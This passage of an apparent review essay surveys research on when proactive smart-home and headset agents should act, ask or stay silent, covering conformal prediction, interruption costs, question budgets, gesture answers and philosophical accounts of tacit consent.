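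Each list also includes "none". If "none" receives 0.4, the real options share the remaining 0.6, and Trail does not rescale them to add up to 1. This lets the agent register that nothing on the list fits, whereas a model limited to real devices would have to name one.

Masood and colleagues told three small language models to "turn off the light" in a home with one light in the living room and another on the balcony. All three turned off the living room light. The agent Trail refused because the request did not identify which light. But when asked to "make it a bit warmer" in a room at 21 degrees, Trail set the thermostat to 26. It checks its confidence in the room, device and operation before it selects a temperature, so uncertainty about "a bit" cannot cause a refusal. In the bedroom at 11 pm, Trail could correctly infer that the resident wants heat and still overheat the room.

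### Conformal prediction

A threshold on a model's confidence is hard to choose because a model can be confident and wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold from past cases. Its method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of answers with a chosen probability of containing the right one.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible actions, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the probability it gives each option's letter becomes that option's score. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length.

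To set the cut-off, the designer collects N past cases with known answers and notes the score that the model gave the correct option in each. The cut-off is the highest value that the correct option still reached in at least

⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

of those cases, where ε is the acceptable failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 cases and a target of 85 per cent, this is 341 cases. Ren and colleagues also make the target slightly stricter, to allow for the chance that a particular collection of past cases was unrepresentative.

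Suppose the cut-off comes out at 0.20, and the model scores the mutter as follows, with nothing left over for the unlisted option:

| Possible response | Score | Reaches 0.20? |
|---|---|---|
| Warm the bedroom | 0.55 | Yes |
| Close the window | 0.30 | Yes |
| Warm the whole flat | 0.10 | No |
| Do nothing, because it was not a request | 0.05 | No |

The agent acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise. Here two remain, so it asks whether the resident wants the heating turned up or the window closed, although it considers the heating more likely than everything else combined. If a sensor then shows that the window is already closed, the score for warming the bedroom might rise to 0.80. If the other 0.20 is split among the alternatives, none of them remains, and the agent turns up the bedroom heating without asking.

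For new cases like the past ones, the surviving set is guaranteed to contain the right option at least 85 per cent of the time, even if the model's scores are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters, KnowNo still met its target but asked for help more often. Jin and colleagues object that a model's confidence in its words is a poor guide to the physical state of a home. Their objection is a reason to expect KnowNo to ask many questions, but the guarantee still holds.

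The 85 per cent is an average over all cases, and accuracy can be lower when the agent acts without asking. For example, an agent might interpret 1,000 remarks. In 400 of them only one option survives, and it is right 300 times. In the other 600 several options survive, and they include the right one 550 times. The sets contain the right option in 850 of the 1,000 cases, so the 85 per cent guarantee holds, but the agent is right only 75 per cent of the time when it acts without asking.

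KnowNo's overall success rate depends on a person picking the right option from the set. In an office kitchen, a robot using it chose correct plans in 87 per cent of trials but asked for help in 67 per cent. A version that never asked was right 62 per cent of the time. For an agent that can't ask, the method is still useful as a warning that the evidence is thin, but it doesn't help the agent choose what to do next. The cut-off also ignores harm, so an unwanted draught and an overheated baby count equally as failures. Horvitz's thresholds do include harm, but they need accurate probabilities.

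The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the old ones, and homes change. A couple may collect their past cases in autumn, when "it's freezing" nearly always meant "turn up the heating". By January they have a baby, whose room they keep cool, and the same words now mean "close the window". The agent could find a single surviving option, act on it and be wrong most nights, and the calculation would not reveal the change. At one unclear remark a night, collecting 400 new cases would take over a year, so the earliest would come from a different season and perhaps a different household.

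Some versions adjust as they go. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) makes the set larger after a miss and smaller after a success, which restores the target rate as a long-run average. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to robots that receive human feedback only some of the time. Both methods need someone to reveal the right answer at least occasionally, so if a resident falls asleep cold and says nothing in the morning, the agent has no sign that it missed.

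Ren and colleagues state two further assumptions: the text given to the model describes the surroundings correctly, and people answer questions faithfully. If the microphone picked up the guest's voice but the text lists the speaker as "resident", the cut-off is applied to the wrong case.

### Deciding when to act without a large model

An agent can start reasoning when a person speaks. Much of the time, though, the person says nothing, and the agent must decide whether to help after each event it detects, such as a door opening or a lamp going off. Running a large language model on every event is slow and expensive, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much smaller model for this decision in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*

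Their model represents a person's activity as a graph. Each event is a node, and so is each file, application, web page or search that an event involves. Links connect events to the things they involve and to the events just before and after. If someone opens the same document three times, all three events link to one node, so the model does not have to infer from text that they involve the same document. After information passes along the links in three rounds, the model estimates the probability that the current event warrants help and ranks the items that the help might concern. If the probability is at least 0.5, a language model writes a suggestion.

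The graph model has 1.16 million trainable parameters, plus a fixed text encoder of 109 million. Liu and colleagues compared it with eight other triggers on recorded desktop work. They measured AUC, the chance that a trigger gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment that needed help than to one that did not. Random guessing would score 0.5. The graph model scored 0.738, and the best language model trigger scored 0.668. The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server, while the language models took 40 to 3,927.

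On this evidence, an agent does not need a large language model to decide when to act. However, the language models used as triggers in the comparison were small, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the graph model still ranked about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Adding the complete graph system raised the average quality score of 14 language models by 16.7 points out of 100, but most of that gain did not come from better timing. When Liu and colleagues kept everything else and had the language models make a suggestion at every event, the average fell by only 3.2 points. Replacing the selected items with random ones lowered it by 8.6 points.

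The model's probabilities are also poorly calibrated, differing from the real frequencies by about 0.33 on average. A designer could use its scores to rank moments, but would have to recalibrate them before using them as p in Horvitz's rule. The study's data came from desktop computers, with an additional test on phones, rather than from homes. The design might transfer to a house, which also has events and recurring objects, but a motion sensor often can't tell who walked past, whereas a computer records exactly which file someone opened.

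### What people leave behind and what they correct

Some evidence of what people want is already in the room. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, consider a robot that enters a room and finds an intact vase in the middle of the floor. People have been walking through the room for some time, and if they did not care about the vase they would probably have broken it by now. The robot can therefore infer that it should walk around the vase, although nobody has told it to. The method considers the histories that could have produced the present state, and favours the preferences that make that state likely:

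P(preference | state) ∝ P(preference) × P(state | preference)

In the bedroom example, the state might be an open window. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 that the resident likes to sleep with it open. A resident who likes it open leaves it open on 90 per cent of nights, and one who does not leaves it open on 20 per cent. Finding it open raises the probability to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82, so the agent has a good reason not to close it in response to the mutter.

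The result depends on the agent's assumptions about how people behave. If residents who dislike an open window often forget to close it, and it stays open on 60 per cent of their nights, the probability rises only to 0.60. The guest may have opened the window, in which case it reflects the guest's preference, or the agent may have opened it that afternoon to air the room. Unless the agent keeps a record of its own actions, it could mistake the result of one for a sign of what the resident likes. Some states carry no information about preferences. A vase in a corner where nobody walks would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it. Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds where the software knew exactly how actions changed the room, an advantage no home agent has.

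When people physically correct a machine, they provide more direct evidence. Bajcsy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, studied people who push a robot arm while it is carrying something. A conventional controller resists the push or returns to its original path afterwards. Their robot treats the push as information about what the person wants, such as keeping a cup closer to the table, and changes the rest of its movement:

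new weights = old weights + step size × (features of corrected path − features of planned path)

The features are measurable properties of a path, such as the cup's height, and the weights represent how much the person values each one. The same approach would work for a thermostat. If the agent sets it to 21 degrees and the resident turns it down to 19, the agent can lower its estimate of the resident's preferred temperature.

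But a correction doesn't come with a reason. The resident may have turned the heating down because the room was too warm, because the boiler was noisy, or because the baby's room shares the same circuit, and each reason calls for different behaviour tomorrow. A driver who takes hold of the steering wheel may be avoiding a pothole, not objecting to the route. Some people set a thermostat to 25 because they think the room will reach 20 sooner, so an agent that took the number literally would learn a preference they do not have. People also change things by accident, since pushing a robot's arm down can tilt the cup it is holding. In a follow-up study in 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore had the robot learn about only one feature from each correction.

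A correction can also reflect distrust. In a study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that trust dropped sharply after an agent misjudged a single time how much to do on its own, even though its work was correct. Trust did not always recover when the agent later behaved as the person preferred. If a heating agent made this mistake one night, a resident might override its next adjustment even if the temperature was right, and the agent would then wrongly learn that the resident wanted a different temperature.

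### More sensing and the on-device reply

Inferring more accurately what people mean seems to require more sensing, which itself needs consent. The systems that interpret pointing and "my room" depend on cameras, directional microphones, household profiles and sometimes face or voice recognition. They also record people who made no request, such as the guest. An agent that records more so that it can interrupt people less may only be replacing one imposition with another.

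The usual reply is to process the data on a device in the home, which has become practical for some of the work. Masood and colleagues run Trail locally and keep its memory in a home database that stores each person's preferences separately. Liu and colleagues' graph model needs about 220 megabytes of memory and takes 14 milliseconds per event on a laptop, so an agent could monitor activity continuously without sending the data to a company.

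Local processing limits where the data goes, but the microphone still picks up the guest's voice. A record of one resident's habits can also be sensitive if a partner or parent in the home can read it. Liu and colleagues caution that a shared device needs separate graphs and access controls for each user, and limits on how long it keeps data. They also note that their small model passes the activity history to a language model whenever it determines that help is due. If that language model runs in the cloud, part of the record leaves the home.

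Keeping everything local can also reduce accuracy. On the ambiguous requests in *SMH-Bench*, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 72.0 per cent when it could query the home, 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gap was wider in tests by Jung and colleagues, where the requests depended on who was speaking. Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, identified the right device 28.1 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A household that keeps its recordings private may therefore get an agent that more often mistakes one person for another.

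The objection is weaker where the useful evidence is already available. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 30 points on ambiguous requests by looking up the state of rooms and devices, without a camera. In the bedroom, a thermometer and a contact sensor on the window could rule out several interpretations of the mutter without recording anyone's voice, but they could not identify who spoke.

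## Asking at low cost: timing, number of questions and answers by gesture

Only the resident knows whether "it's freezing in here" was a request, and asking would settle it. Under Horvitz's rule, though, asking is worthwhile only if it puts little burden on the person. That burden depends on when the agent asks, how many questions it has already asked, and what the person has to do to reply.

### Picking the moment

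Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people answer emails as a company's personnel manager. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them about every two minutes with a question they had to answer immediately. Not counting the time spent on those questions, people finished the emails faster when interrupted, in a little over 20 minutes instead of nearly 23. They wrote slightly less and made no more errors, but they rated their stress above 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 7 in the uninterrupted round, and reported more frustration and effort.

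Measured by speed and accuracy alone, those interruptions would have seemed harmless. Because a machine can easily record these two measures, an agent that learns from its own logs may underestimate the burden of its questions. Relevant questions also cause stress. The supervisor's questions raised stress by about the same amount whether they were about personnel, like the emails, or about unrelated matters such as hot dogs for the company party.

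In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) found that the timing of an interruption matters. They modelled several tasks to predict how hard people would be thinking at each boundary between steps, then interrupted them at the easiest boundaries, at the hardest, or at random. People interrupted at the easiest boundaries got back to work sooner and were less annoyed. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?*, also compared moments within a task, using methods from research on how people divide what they see into separate events. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* describes similar results from other laboratory work. For example, people programming a video recorder resumed fastest when interrupted just before a new stage.

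In these experiments the researchers knew what the person was doing. A phone usually lacks this information because it may be in a pocket, in a bag or on a desk, as *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* points out. In a house, some signs that an activity has ended are easy to detect, such as a tap stopping or a door closing. The bedside lamp going off is harder to act on, because the resident has finished reading but may also be a few minutes from sleep. An agent that waits for a better moment may lose the chance to ask.

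Never interrupting also has drawbacks. According to Gross and von Kalben (2023), most reviews of this research find that interruptions delay the main task, but reviews also acknowledge benefits. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) found that about a quarter of email notifications made people switch to their email immediately. People valued the notifications even though they knew they were distracting. When asked to turn them off, some people checked their email less often, while others interrupted themselves to check it more often.

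Horvitz based the timing of LookOut, his meeting scheduler, on how long people looked at an email before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. This wait grew with the length of the message along an S-shaped curve, so it changed little among very short or very long messages and most in between. LookOut used a default version of this curve, but could also fit one to a user's history or wait a fixed time that the user chose. How long it left a question open depended on how likely the user was to want help, and it waited longer if the user said "hmmm" or "uh".

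The same method could work for heating. If the resident usually reaches for the thermostat ten minutes after getting into bed, an offer after two minutes is probably too early. But the method needs people to keep doing the job by hand occasionally, because each time shows when they were ready. Once the agent takes over the thermostat, it gets no more examples, so its timing may become outdated when the resident's habits change.

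### Whether an answer would change anything

Before choosing when to ask, an agent can work out whether the answer is worth having. The value of information is how much better the agent's choice would be, on average, if it knew the answer first. In the earlier heating example, an agent that is 56 per cent sure can expect a utility of about 0.56 without asking. If it knew the answer, it would heat the room when the resident wanted heat (utility 1) and leave it alone otherwise (0.9), for an average of about 0.96, so the answer is worth 0.4. That is enough to justify the dim message on the clock, which lowered the resident's utility by 0.2, but not the question spoken beside a sleeping baby, which lowered it by 0.5. An agent that is already 95 per cent sure would gain less than 0.05 from the answer, so it should not ask in either way.

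Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2005), in *Bayesphone*, used this calculation in a mobile phone that decided whether to ring during a meeting or send the caller to voicemail. Its main uncertainty was whether the owner would actually attend the meetings in the calendar. If p is the probability of attending, then

expected cost of a ring = p × (cost during the meeting) + (1 − p) × (usual cost at that hour)

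The owner set these costs in dollars, as the amount they would pay to avoid a ring. They also put a price on missing a call from each group of callers, such as close friends or their manager. The phone rang if missing the call would cost more than the ring. It could also ask the owner about attendance beforehand, and the value of doing so was

value of asking = expected cost of calls without asking − average expected cost after the answer − cost of asking

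Suppose a ring costs $6 in the meeting and $1 otherwise, and the owner is equally likely to attend or not. The phone expects two calls, and missing one would cost $3. Without asking, the expected cost of a ring is $3.50, so the phone sends both callers to voicemail, for a total of $6. If it asks and the owner is attending, it still sends both to voicemail. If the owner is not attending, it rings twice, for $2. The average cost after asking is $4, so the answer is worth $2, and the phone should ask if the question costs less than that. If missing a call would cost $10 instead, the phone should ring whatever the owner says, so the answer is worth nothing even though the owner is still equally likely to attend or not.

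The phone prompted its owner before the meeting began, when replying was easier than it would be during the meeting. It displayed its best guess, which the owner could confirm with one press. If no reply came within three minutes, it used a policy prepared for that case. A desktop computer did the calculations in advance. An agent in a home could ask at eight in the evening where the baby will sleep and whether anyone minds a warmer bedroom, then use the answers at eleven.

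Horvitz and colleagues trained the prediction models on 559 appointments and tested them on 100 others. The models correctly predicted attendance 92 per cent of the time and how disruptive a call would be 81 per cent of the time. Two members of the team used the phone for four months and thought it worked well, but the team did not formally evaluate it. Each of the two spent about two hours labelling past appointments, which is longer than most households would spend setting up a thermostat.

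### A budget for questions

An agent may have a good reason for each question and still ask too many. One remedy is an interruption budget, a fixed limit on the number of questions per task. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested such budgets with eight language models in four customer service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customers, who communicated in text and mostly gave details only when asked. The tests did not include customers who were asleep or occupied, for example by driving or holding a baby.

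Counting questions treats a necessary one and a pointless one alike, so Zhang and colleagues calculated a user-attention cost:

cost = sum over all questions of (1 + reading effort + avoidability)

A language model acting as judge rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A valuable question asks for information that the task requires, that the user can supply, and that the agent can't find in the conversation or look up. The question's cost is 1 plus reading effort (1 − readability/20) plus avoidability (1 − value/10), so it ranges from 1 to 3. "Would you like the bedroom warmer?" might score 18 for readability and 9 for value, for a cost of 1.2. "Is the window open?" is just as easy to read, but if the window has a sensor, the agent can look up the answer, so the question might score only 1 for value and have a cost of 2.

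Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75 per cent of the time. The ratings of value accounted for nearly all of this agreement. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' judgments little better than chance, so shortening a needless question would probably not make it much less tiring. The annotators read the conversations but did not take part in them.

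The table compares each budget with unlimited questions, averaged over the eight models.

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Task reward kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The results in the last column are less favourable than those in the column before it. Agents that never asked questions already earned much of the reward, and limiting agents to one question removed about half of the reward that asking added. Telling the models to ask sparingly, without setting a limit, reduced the burden of asking by only 16 per cent.

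The best limit on questions depends on how well the model asks. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 with no limit asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points of reward, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When Zhang and colleagues applied an illustrative penalty for using attention, the three models that gained most per unit of attention did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

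They also had each model check its questions against a memory before sending them. The memory held the user's replies word for word and, separately, the agent's own findings. The model could approve a question, replace it with a better one or block it. At the same budget, this check reduced the attention cost by a further 13 per cent, while the reward fell from 44.7 to 43.9 out of 100. It removed 20 per cent of the questions rated lowest for value and only 5 per cent of those rated highest. Without the memory, the check removed good and bad questions about equally often.

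In the shopping tasks, the check sometimes treated an option listed on a product page as something the customer was known to want, and blocked the question that would have revealed the customer's preference. A heating agent would make the same mistake if it found the thermostat set to 21 degrees and concluded that the resident liked that temperature. Requiring a documented reason for each blocked question corrected most of the loss in the shopping tasks.

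### Uncertainty and value of information

Zhang and colleagues also tried a gate based on the value of information. The model lists up to five things the user might want and gives each a probability. It then drafts up to four questions, predicts the replies and works out how each would change the probabilities. The agent asks the best question if it would raise the probability of the leading interpretation by more than about 0.27 on average.

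This gate did not reduce the attention cost, which was 30.7 on their scale with the gate and 29.5 with unlimited questions, partly because it did not check every question and sometimes let rejected ones through. In a follow-up with three GPT models, Zhang and colleagues enforced the gate strictly and combined it with the budgets. The agents then asked about as many questions as agents with a budget alone, but earned 4.5 points less reward. The gate's estimate of a question's value did not correlate with the judge's rating.

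Zhang and colleagues caution that these results apply to their version of the gate. That gate favours questions that make the agent more certain, while Bayesphone's calculation counts only what the answer would save. Suppose the household has authorised heating only in the bedroom. Asking whether "in here" meant the bedroom or the whole flat may make the agent much more certain without changing what it does. The gate could pass that question, but Bayesphone's formula would give it no value.

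### Permission outside the budget

The budgets in this experiment covered optional questions. Login checks and confirmations that the company's rules required did not count towards the limit. Once an agent used up its budget, it had to continue with the information it had, using defaults and its best judgment.

That may be acceptable when the agent doesn't know which colour of shirt a customer wants, but it would be wrong when a request for permission goes unanswered. A home agent that can ask one question a night, and uses it to find out which room is cold, must not then open the window without permission because it has no questions left. Requests for permission therefore need separate treatment, and when the agent can't make one, it should leave the action undone. However, exempting these requests from the budget removes the limit on how many the household receives, and people notice prompts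 less when they see them often.

Question budgets would probably work differently in a home for other reasons too. A customer who has contacted a company expects a few questions, while a resident in bed may not want any. The results also depended on how the simulated customers behaved. In one comparison with a budget of one question, checking questions against memory raised GPT-6 Astra's reward by 11.7 points when customers disclosed only what the model asked for. The same check lowered the reward by 2.5 points when customers followed the benchmarks' original instructions. People at home vary at least as much in how much information they volunteer.

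### Questions and answers without speech

A well-timed question can still be too intrusive. Hinckley, Pierce and colleagues (2005), in *Foreground and Background Interaction with Sensor-Enhanced Mobile Devices*, distinguish between foreground and background interaction. In the foreground, a person attends to the device and acts on it deliberately. In the background, the person's attention is elsewhere or divided, and the device takes its input from what they would be doing anyway. Hinckley and colleagues argue that designers also have to plan for the moves between the two. A silent question is such a move, because it draws the person's attention to something the system was handling in the background.

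The design researcher Wendy Ju uses the term implicit interaction for exchanges that do not depend on explicit commands. Her framework sorts interactions by how much attention they demand and by whether the person or the system initiates them. The system initiates both a spoken "Shall I turn up the heating?" and a dim "warmer?" on the bedside clock, but the second demands much less attention. In work on an electronic whiteboard, Ju and her colleagues described three techniques that help people stay in control of a system that acts first. The system shows how it has interpreted the person's actions, shows what it is about to do, and lets the person override it. The clock could do all three with the words "Bedroom 15°. Heat to 19°?" and a button for no.

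Sensible Agent, Google's headset software, works out such a question for its wearer. A pause in activity or a steady gaze can prompt it to check the scene for things such as full hands or other people nearby. The prototype could not detect everything it used, so Du and Lee entered some facts by hand, such as how familiar the wearer was with the task and whether they were in a hurry.

Next, the model decides what to offer and how to ask. It can show several choices, ask a yes-or-no question about one action, or display only an icon. Du and Lee intend icons for actions that are very likely to be welcome and would do little harm if they were not. The model works from six examples from a study in which 40 people said what help they would want in everyday scenes. Overall, they preferred several choices in 42 per cent of cases, a yes-or-no question in 36 per cent and an icon in 22 per cent. In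 socially sensitive situations, the share for icons rose to 40 per cent. Few people preferred the same format throughout even a single activity such as cooking, so one fixed setting per user would often have been wrong.

Finally, the software enables the ways of answering that suit the situation. It turns off speech in a noisy public place, and gaze when the question is only spoken, since there is nothing to look at. Each kind of answer has a rule for what counts:

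| Answer | What the headset accepts |
|---|---|
| Nod or shake of the head | Three or four changes of direction within a set time |
| Tilt of the head, to choose an option | About 17 degrees to the left or right, or 23 degrees back |
| Hand sign | A thumb up or down, or one to three fingers, held for a second |
| Gaze | Facing an option for 3.5 seconds |
| Speech | "Yes", "no" or a number, recognised with a confidence of at least 0.7 |

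It can also recognise a hummed "uh-huh", using a classifier that Du and Lee trained on 30 affirmative hums, 30 negative hums and 120 samples of background noise. After the wearer answers, a language model writes the reply and the headset speaks it.

Du and Lee compared Sensible Agent with a voice assistant that waited for spoken requests. Ten people tried both in scenes such as a restaurant, a bus and a kitchen, some staged in a room and others shown as 360-degree video. They rated mental demand at 21.1 out of 100 for Sensible Agent and 65.0 for the voice assistant. Their preference ratings were 6.0 out of 7 for Sensible Agent and 3.8 for the voice assistant. But Sensible Agent was slower, taking 28.5 seconds from prompt to final response compared with 16.4 for the voice assistant, because the wearer first had to read an offer and accept it. Ratings of general usability did not differ significantly.

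The reduction in mental demand is large, but the experiment changed two things at once. With Sensible Agent, people could answer without speaking, and they didn't have to think of a request. Du and Lee attribute the reduction mainly to not having to think of a request. If they are right, a nod would save less effort for someone who already knows what they want. The participants all worked at Google. They tapped the headset when they were ready, and an experimenter then triggered the system. The results therefore support this way of asking, but an agent in use would also have to decide when to ask.

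### Proposing an action at home

An experiment presented in 2024 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, explored what people want from an assistant that speaks first. Six people each spent about two and a half hours in a rented studio flat, cooking, exercising or watching television. They believed they were talking to software, but for each of them another participant was secretly playing the assistant, a method known as Wizard of Oz. This participant watched through four cameras, typed sentences for a speaker to read aloud, and controlled the lights, blinds, television and music.

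The hidden operators gave some information without asking, such as that it had started to rain. But they always asked before operating a device, even when the answer looked obvious and they could have acted silently. The residents said in interviews that they wanted to be asked. One resident was playing the guitar over background music when the assistant offered to turn the music down. He wanted exactly that, but would have objected if the assistant had done it without asking. Another accepted an offer to stop the music as she started a film, and explained that she might sometimes want both.

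These interviews are better evidence than the operators' behaviour, because the researchers had told the operators to respect the residents' control. The interviews illustrate the difference between wanting something and permitting it.

The assistant spoke up about 30 times in each session, and no resident reported being annoyed. That rate is not a good target for a household, because the residents were awake, alone and trying something new for an afternoon or evening. One said he would want fewer suggestions with other people around.

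The residents often turned down or ignored suggestions that they liked. One told the assistant to leave the television on but hoped that it would offer again another time. Another found some health information useful but didn't respond because he saw no need to reply to a machine. An agent that treated each refusal as a lasting dislike would have stopped making offers that people valued. An agent that can hold a conversation can ask what the person meant, but one that receives only a shake of the head has no further information.

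### How much a gesture can convey

A yes-or-no answer can distinguish two possibilities, and a tilt of the head towards one of three options can distinguish three, but the mutter could mean many more things. Four actions, four temperatures and four durations make 64 combinations, and the agent would need to ask six yes-or-no questions to identify the right one. That is too many for someone in bed, so the agent has to choose most of the details itself and ask about the result.

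The wording of the prompt therefore determines what a nod means. A nod at "Warmer?" accepts an unstated temperature for an unstated time, and the resident may have imagined one degree while the agent was planning four. "Bedroom to 19° until midnight?" takes longer to read but leaves the agent less to fill in. A refusal is harder to interpret because it may mean that the resident isn't cold, would rather have the window closed, or objects to being asked at this hour. The safest response is to do nothing and not assume which reason applies.

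Gestures also exclude some people. Someone with a stiff neck may be unable to nod three times, and a tremor can prevent a hand sign from lasting a full second. A blind person can't look at an icon. In some places, including Bulgaria, people traditionally shake their heads for yes. Other limits are temporary. A parent with a baby on one arm and a bottle in the other hand can't make any of the hand signs, and Du and Lee note earlier research which found that pinching the fingers to select something takes much longer while walking. Sensible Agent helps by allowing several kinds of answer at once. But if a person can't make any of the enabled signals, the agent must not treat the lack of a refusal as acceptance.

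### Accidental answers

An agent can mistake ordinary nods for answers. People nod at friends and in time to music, and a listener nodding along to a story could easily make the three or four changes of direction that Sensible Agent requires. Gaze has a similar weakness, because people have to look at a question to read it. The prototype therefore requires a gaze of 3.5 seconds. However, it estimates gaze from the direction of the head, so someone who faces an option for that long while thinking about something else will select it.

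Stricter rules reduce accidental answers but cause the system to miss more real ones. If a hand sign had to last three seconds instead of one, fewer stray movements would count as answers, but more people would give up or have to start again. The system can also ignore any gesture made when no question is on display.

The false-acceptance rate measures this kind of error as the share of occasions on which the system registers a yes that nobody gave. Du and Lee's comparison of effort, preference and speed doesn't include this rate for any of their signals, and it would probably be higher in a busy kitchen than in a laboratory. A manufacturer would need to measure it in ordinary homes, with people talking, eating and moving about, before treating a gesture as permission.

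The tolerable rate of accidental yeses depends on how often the agent asks. If it makes ten offers a day that nobody answers, and wrongly registers a yes for 5 per cent of them, it will take an unauthorised action every other day, or about 180 a year. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would take about four a year. A household might not mind that many unwanted changes to a reading lamp, but it would be a serious fault if the agent opened the front door that often.

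A gesture is also weaker evidence when the offer was a poor guess. Suppose that people who want an action nod at the offer 80 per cent of the time, and that the system registers a nod from 5 per cent of those who don't. If the agent was 60 per cent sure that the person wanted the action, a nod raises this to 96 per cent. If it was only 10 per cent sure, a nod raises this to 64 per cent, so more than a third of such nods come from people who did not want the action. An agent that makes many speculative offers will therefore register many false agreements, even with a good detector.

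Requiring two signals, such as a nod and a thumbs up, would reduce the error rate from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent if the errors were independent. They may not be, since a person in a lively conversation is likely to be moving both head and hands. Asking for both signals also doubles the effort and excludes more people.

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a brain response that tends to appear after a person notices an error, and a watch can detect a faster pulse. These signals may help an agent infer that something is wrong. But a person giving consent must be able to withhold it, and people don't decide to produce these signals and can't easily hold them back, so the signals can't serve as permission even if the detector is accurate.

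The same signals are more useful for stopping an action than for starting one. If an agent pauses the heating because it wrongly detected a frown or head shake, the resident usually loses a few minutes of warmth, but if it starts something because it wrongly detected a nod, it has acted without permission. An agent can therefore require a clear signal before it starts an action but stop on a weak or ambiguous one, unless stopping halfway is dangerous.

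### Actions that need more than a nod

A nod is enough if the prompt describes the action completely, the action affects little beyond the person who nodded, and that person can notice and reverse it. Raising the bedroom temperature by one degree for twenty minutes comes close to meeting these conditions if the resident sleeps there alone. Closing the motorised window is more doubtful because the noise may wake the baby, and reopening the window would not reverse that.

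A gesture is not enough to authorise unlocking an outside door, making a payment, switching off a smoke alarm or sending a recording out of the home. One accidental yes could do lasting harm in each of these cases, and a short prompt can't show everything the person would be agreeing to. For the same reasons, a gesture is not enough to change the agent's own limits. A person may nod to accept 19 degrees tonight, but that should not let the agent choose the temperature every night from then on.

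For these actions the agent needs a signal that is hard to give by accident and identifies who gave it, such as a code or a fingerprint on a phone that displays the full details. A headset normally has one wearer, so it is fairly clear who nodded, but a camera in a shared room may pick up a guest nodding at a question meant for the resident. If nobody can give the stronger signal because the resident is asleep or out, the agent has to leave the door locked and not make the payment.

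## When silence counts as agreement

Suppose the bedside clock shows "Heating to 19° in 2 minutes" beside a button marked "No", and the agent will go ahead unless someone presses the button. Those two minutes are a veto period, when a person can stop an announced action before it starts. Whether a resident's silence then counts as consent depends partly on what consent is.

### State of mind or communication

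Philosophers disagree about what consent is. On the mental-state view, a person consents by having a certain attitude, whether or not anyone else learns of it. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander defends this view in *The Ontology of Consent* (2014), describing the attitude as roughly a decision to waive one's objection to what another person does. Tom Dougherty argues in *Yes Means Yes* (2015) that a person must communicate consent in order to give it.

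Neither view treats consent as a kind of wanting, but they disagree about silence. Suppose the resident reads the notice on the clock, thinks "fine" and rolls over. On the mental-state view, the resident consented at that moment, and the silence is only evidence of it. On the communication view, the resident consented only if the silence conveyed it, which requires everyone concerned to understand that no answer means yes. Now suppose the resident minds but can't be bothered to reach for the button. On the mental-state view, the resident hasn't consented, though the agent has a decent excuse for thinking otherwise. On the communication view, the resident may well have consented, however grudgingly, if they knew how the agent would take the silence.

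One argument for the mental-state view is that it seems odd for someone who sincerely waived an objection to be wronged merely because the message got lost. An argument for the communication view is that consent changes what other people may do, and they can't act on a fact that exists only in somebody's head. Promises seem to work the same way, since a promise isn't binding if nobody hears it.

The dispute matters less to a designer than one might expect, because an agent can only observe outward signs. Even if consent is a state of mind, the agent has to estimate how strongly silence indicates it. Suppose 60 per cent of residents would accept the heating, and nine in ten of those who object will press "No" if they see the notice. If everyone sees it, silence raises the probability that a resident accepts from 60 to 94 per cent. If only half see it, the figure is 73 per cent. If one in ten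 sees it, the figure is 62 per cent, so the agent learns almost nothing from silence.

### Simmons's conditions

Political philosophers have argued about silence for centuries, because governments claim authority over people who never agreed to it. John Locke held that anyone who uses a government's territory tacitly consents to its laws, even by "barely travelling freely on the highway". David Hume replied that this is like saying a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

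A. John Simmons, in *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation* (1976), worked out when silence does count. In his example, the chairman of a company board announces that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and the members have thereby agreed, provided that none of them was asleep or failed to hear. Simmons drew several conditions from cases like this:

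- It is clear that the person's consent is in question, and the person is aware of this.
- There is a definite and reasonably long period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
- The person can tell when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

Hume's example of the passenger fails the first and last conditions. The notice on the clock meets them all well if the resident is awake and facing it, because it has a countdown and a button, and pressing the button only leaves the bedroom cold. The notice fails if the resident is asleep. It also fails for the guest in the next room, who can't see the clock and may not know that the house makes announcements.

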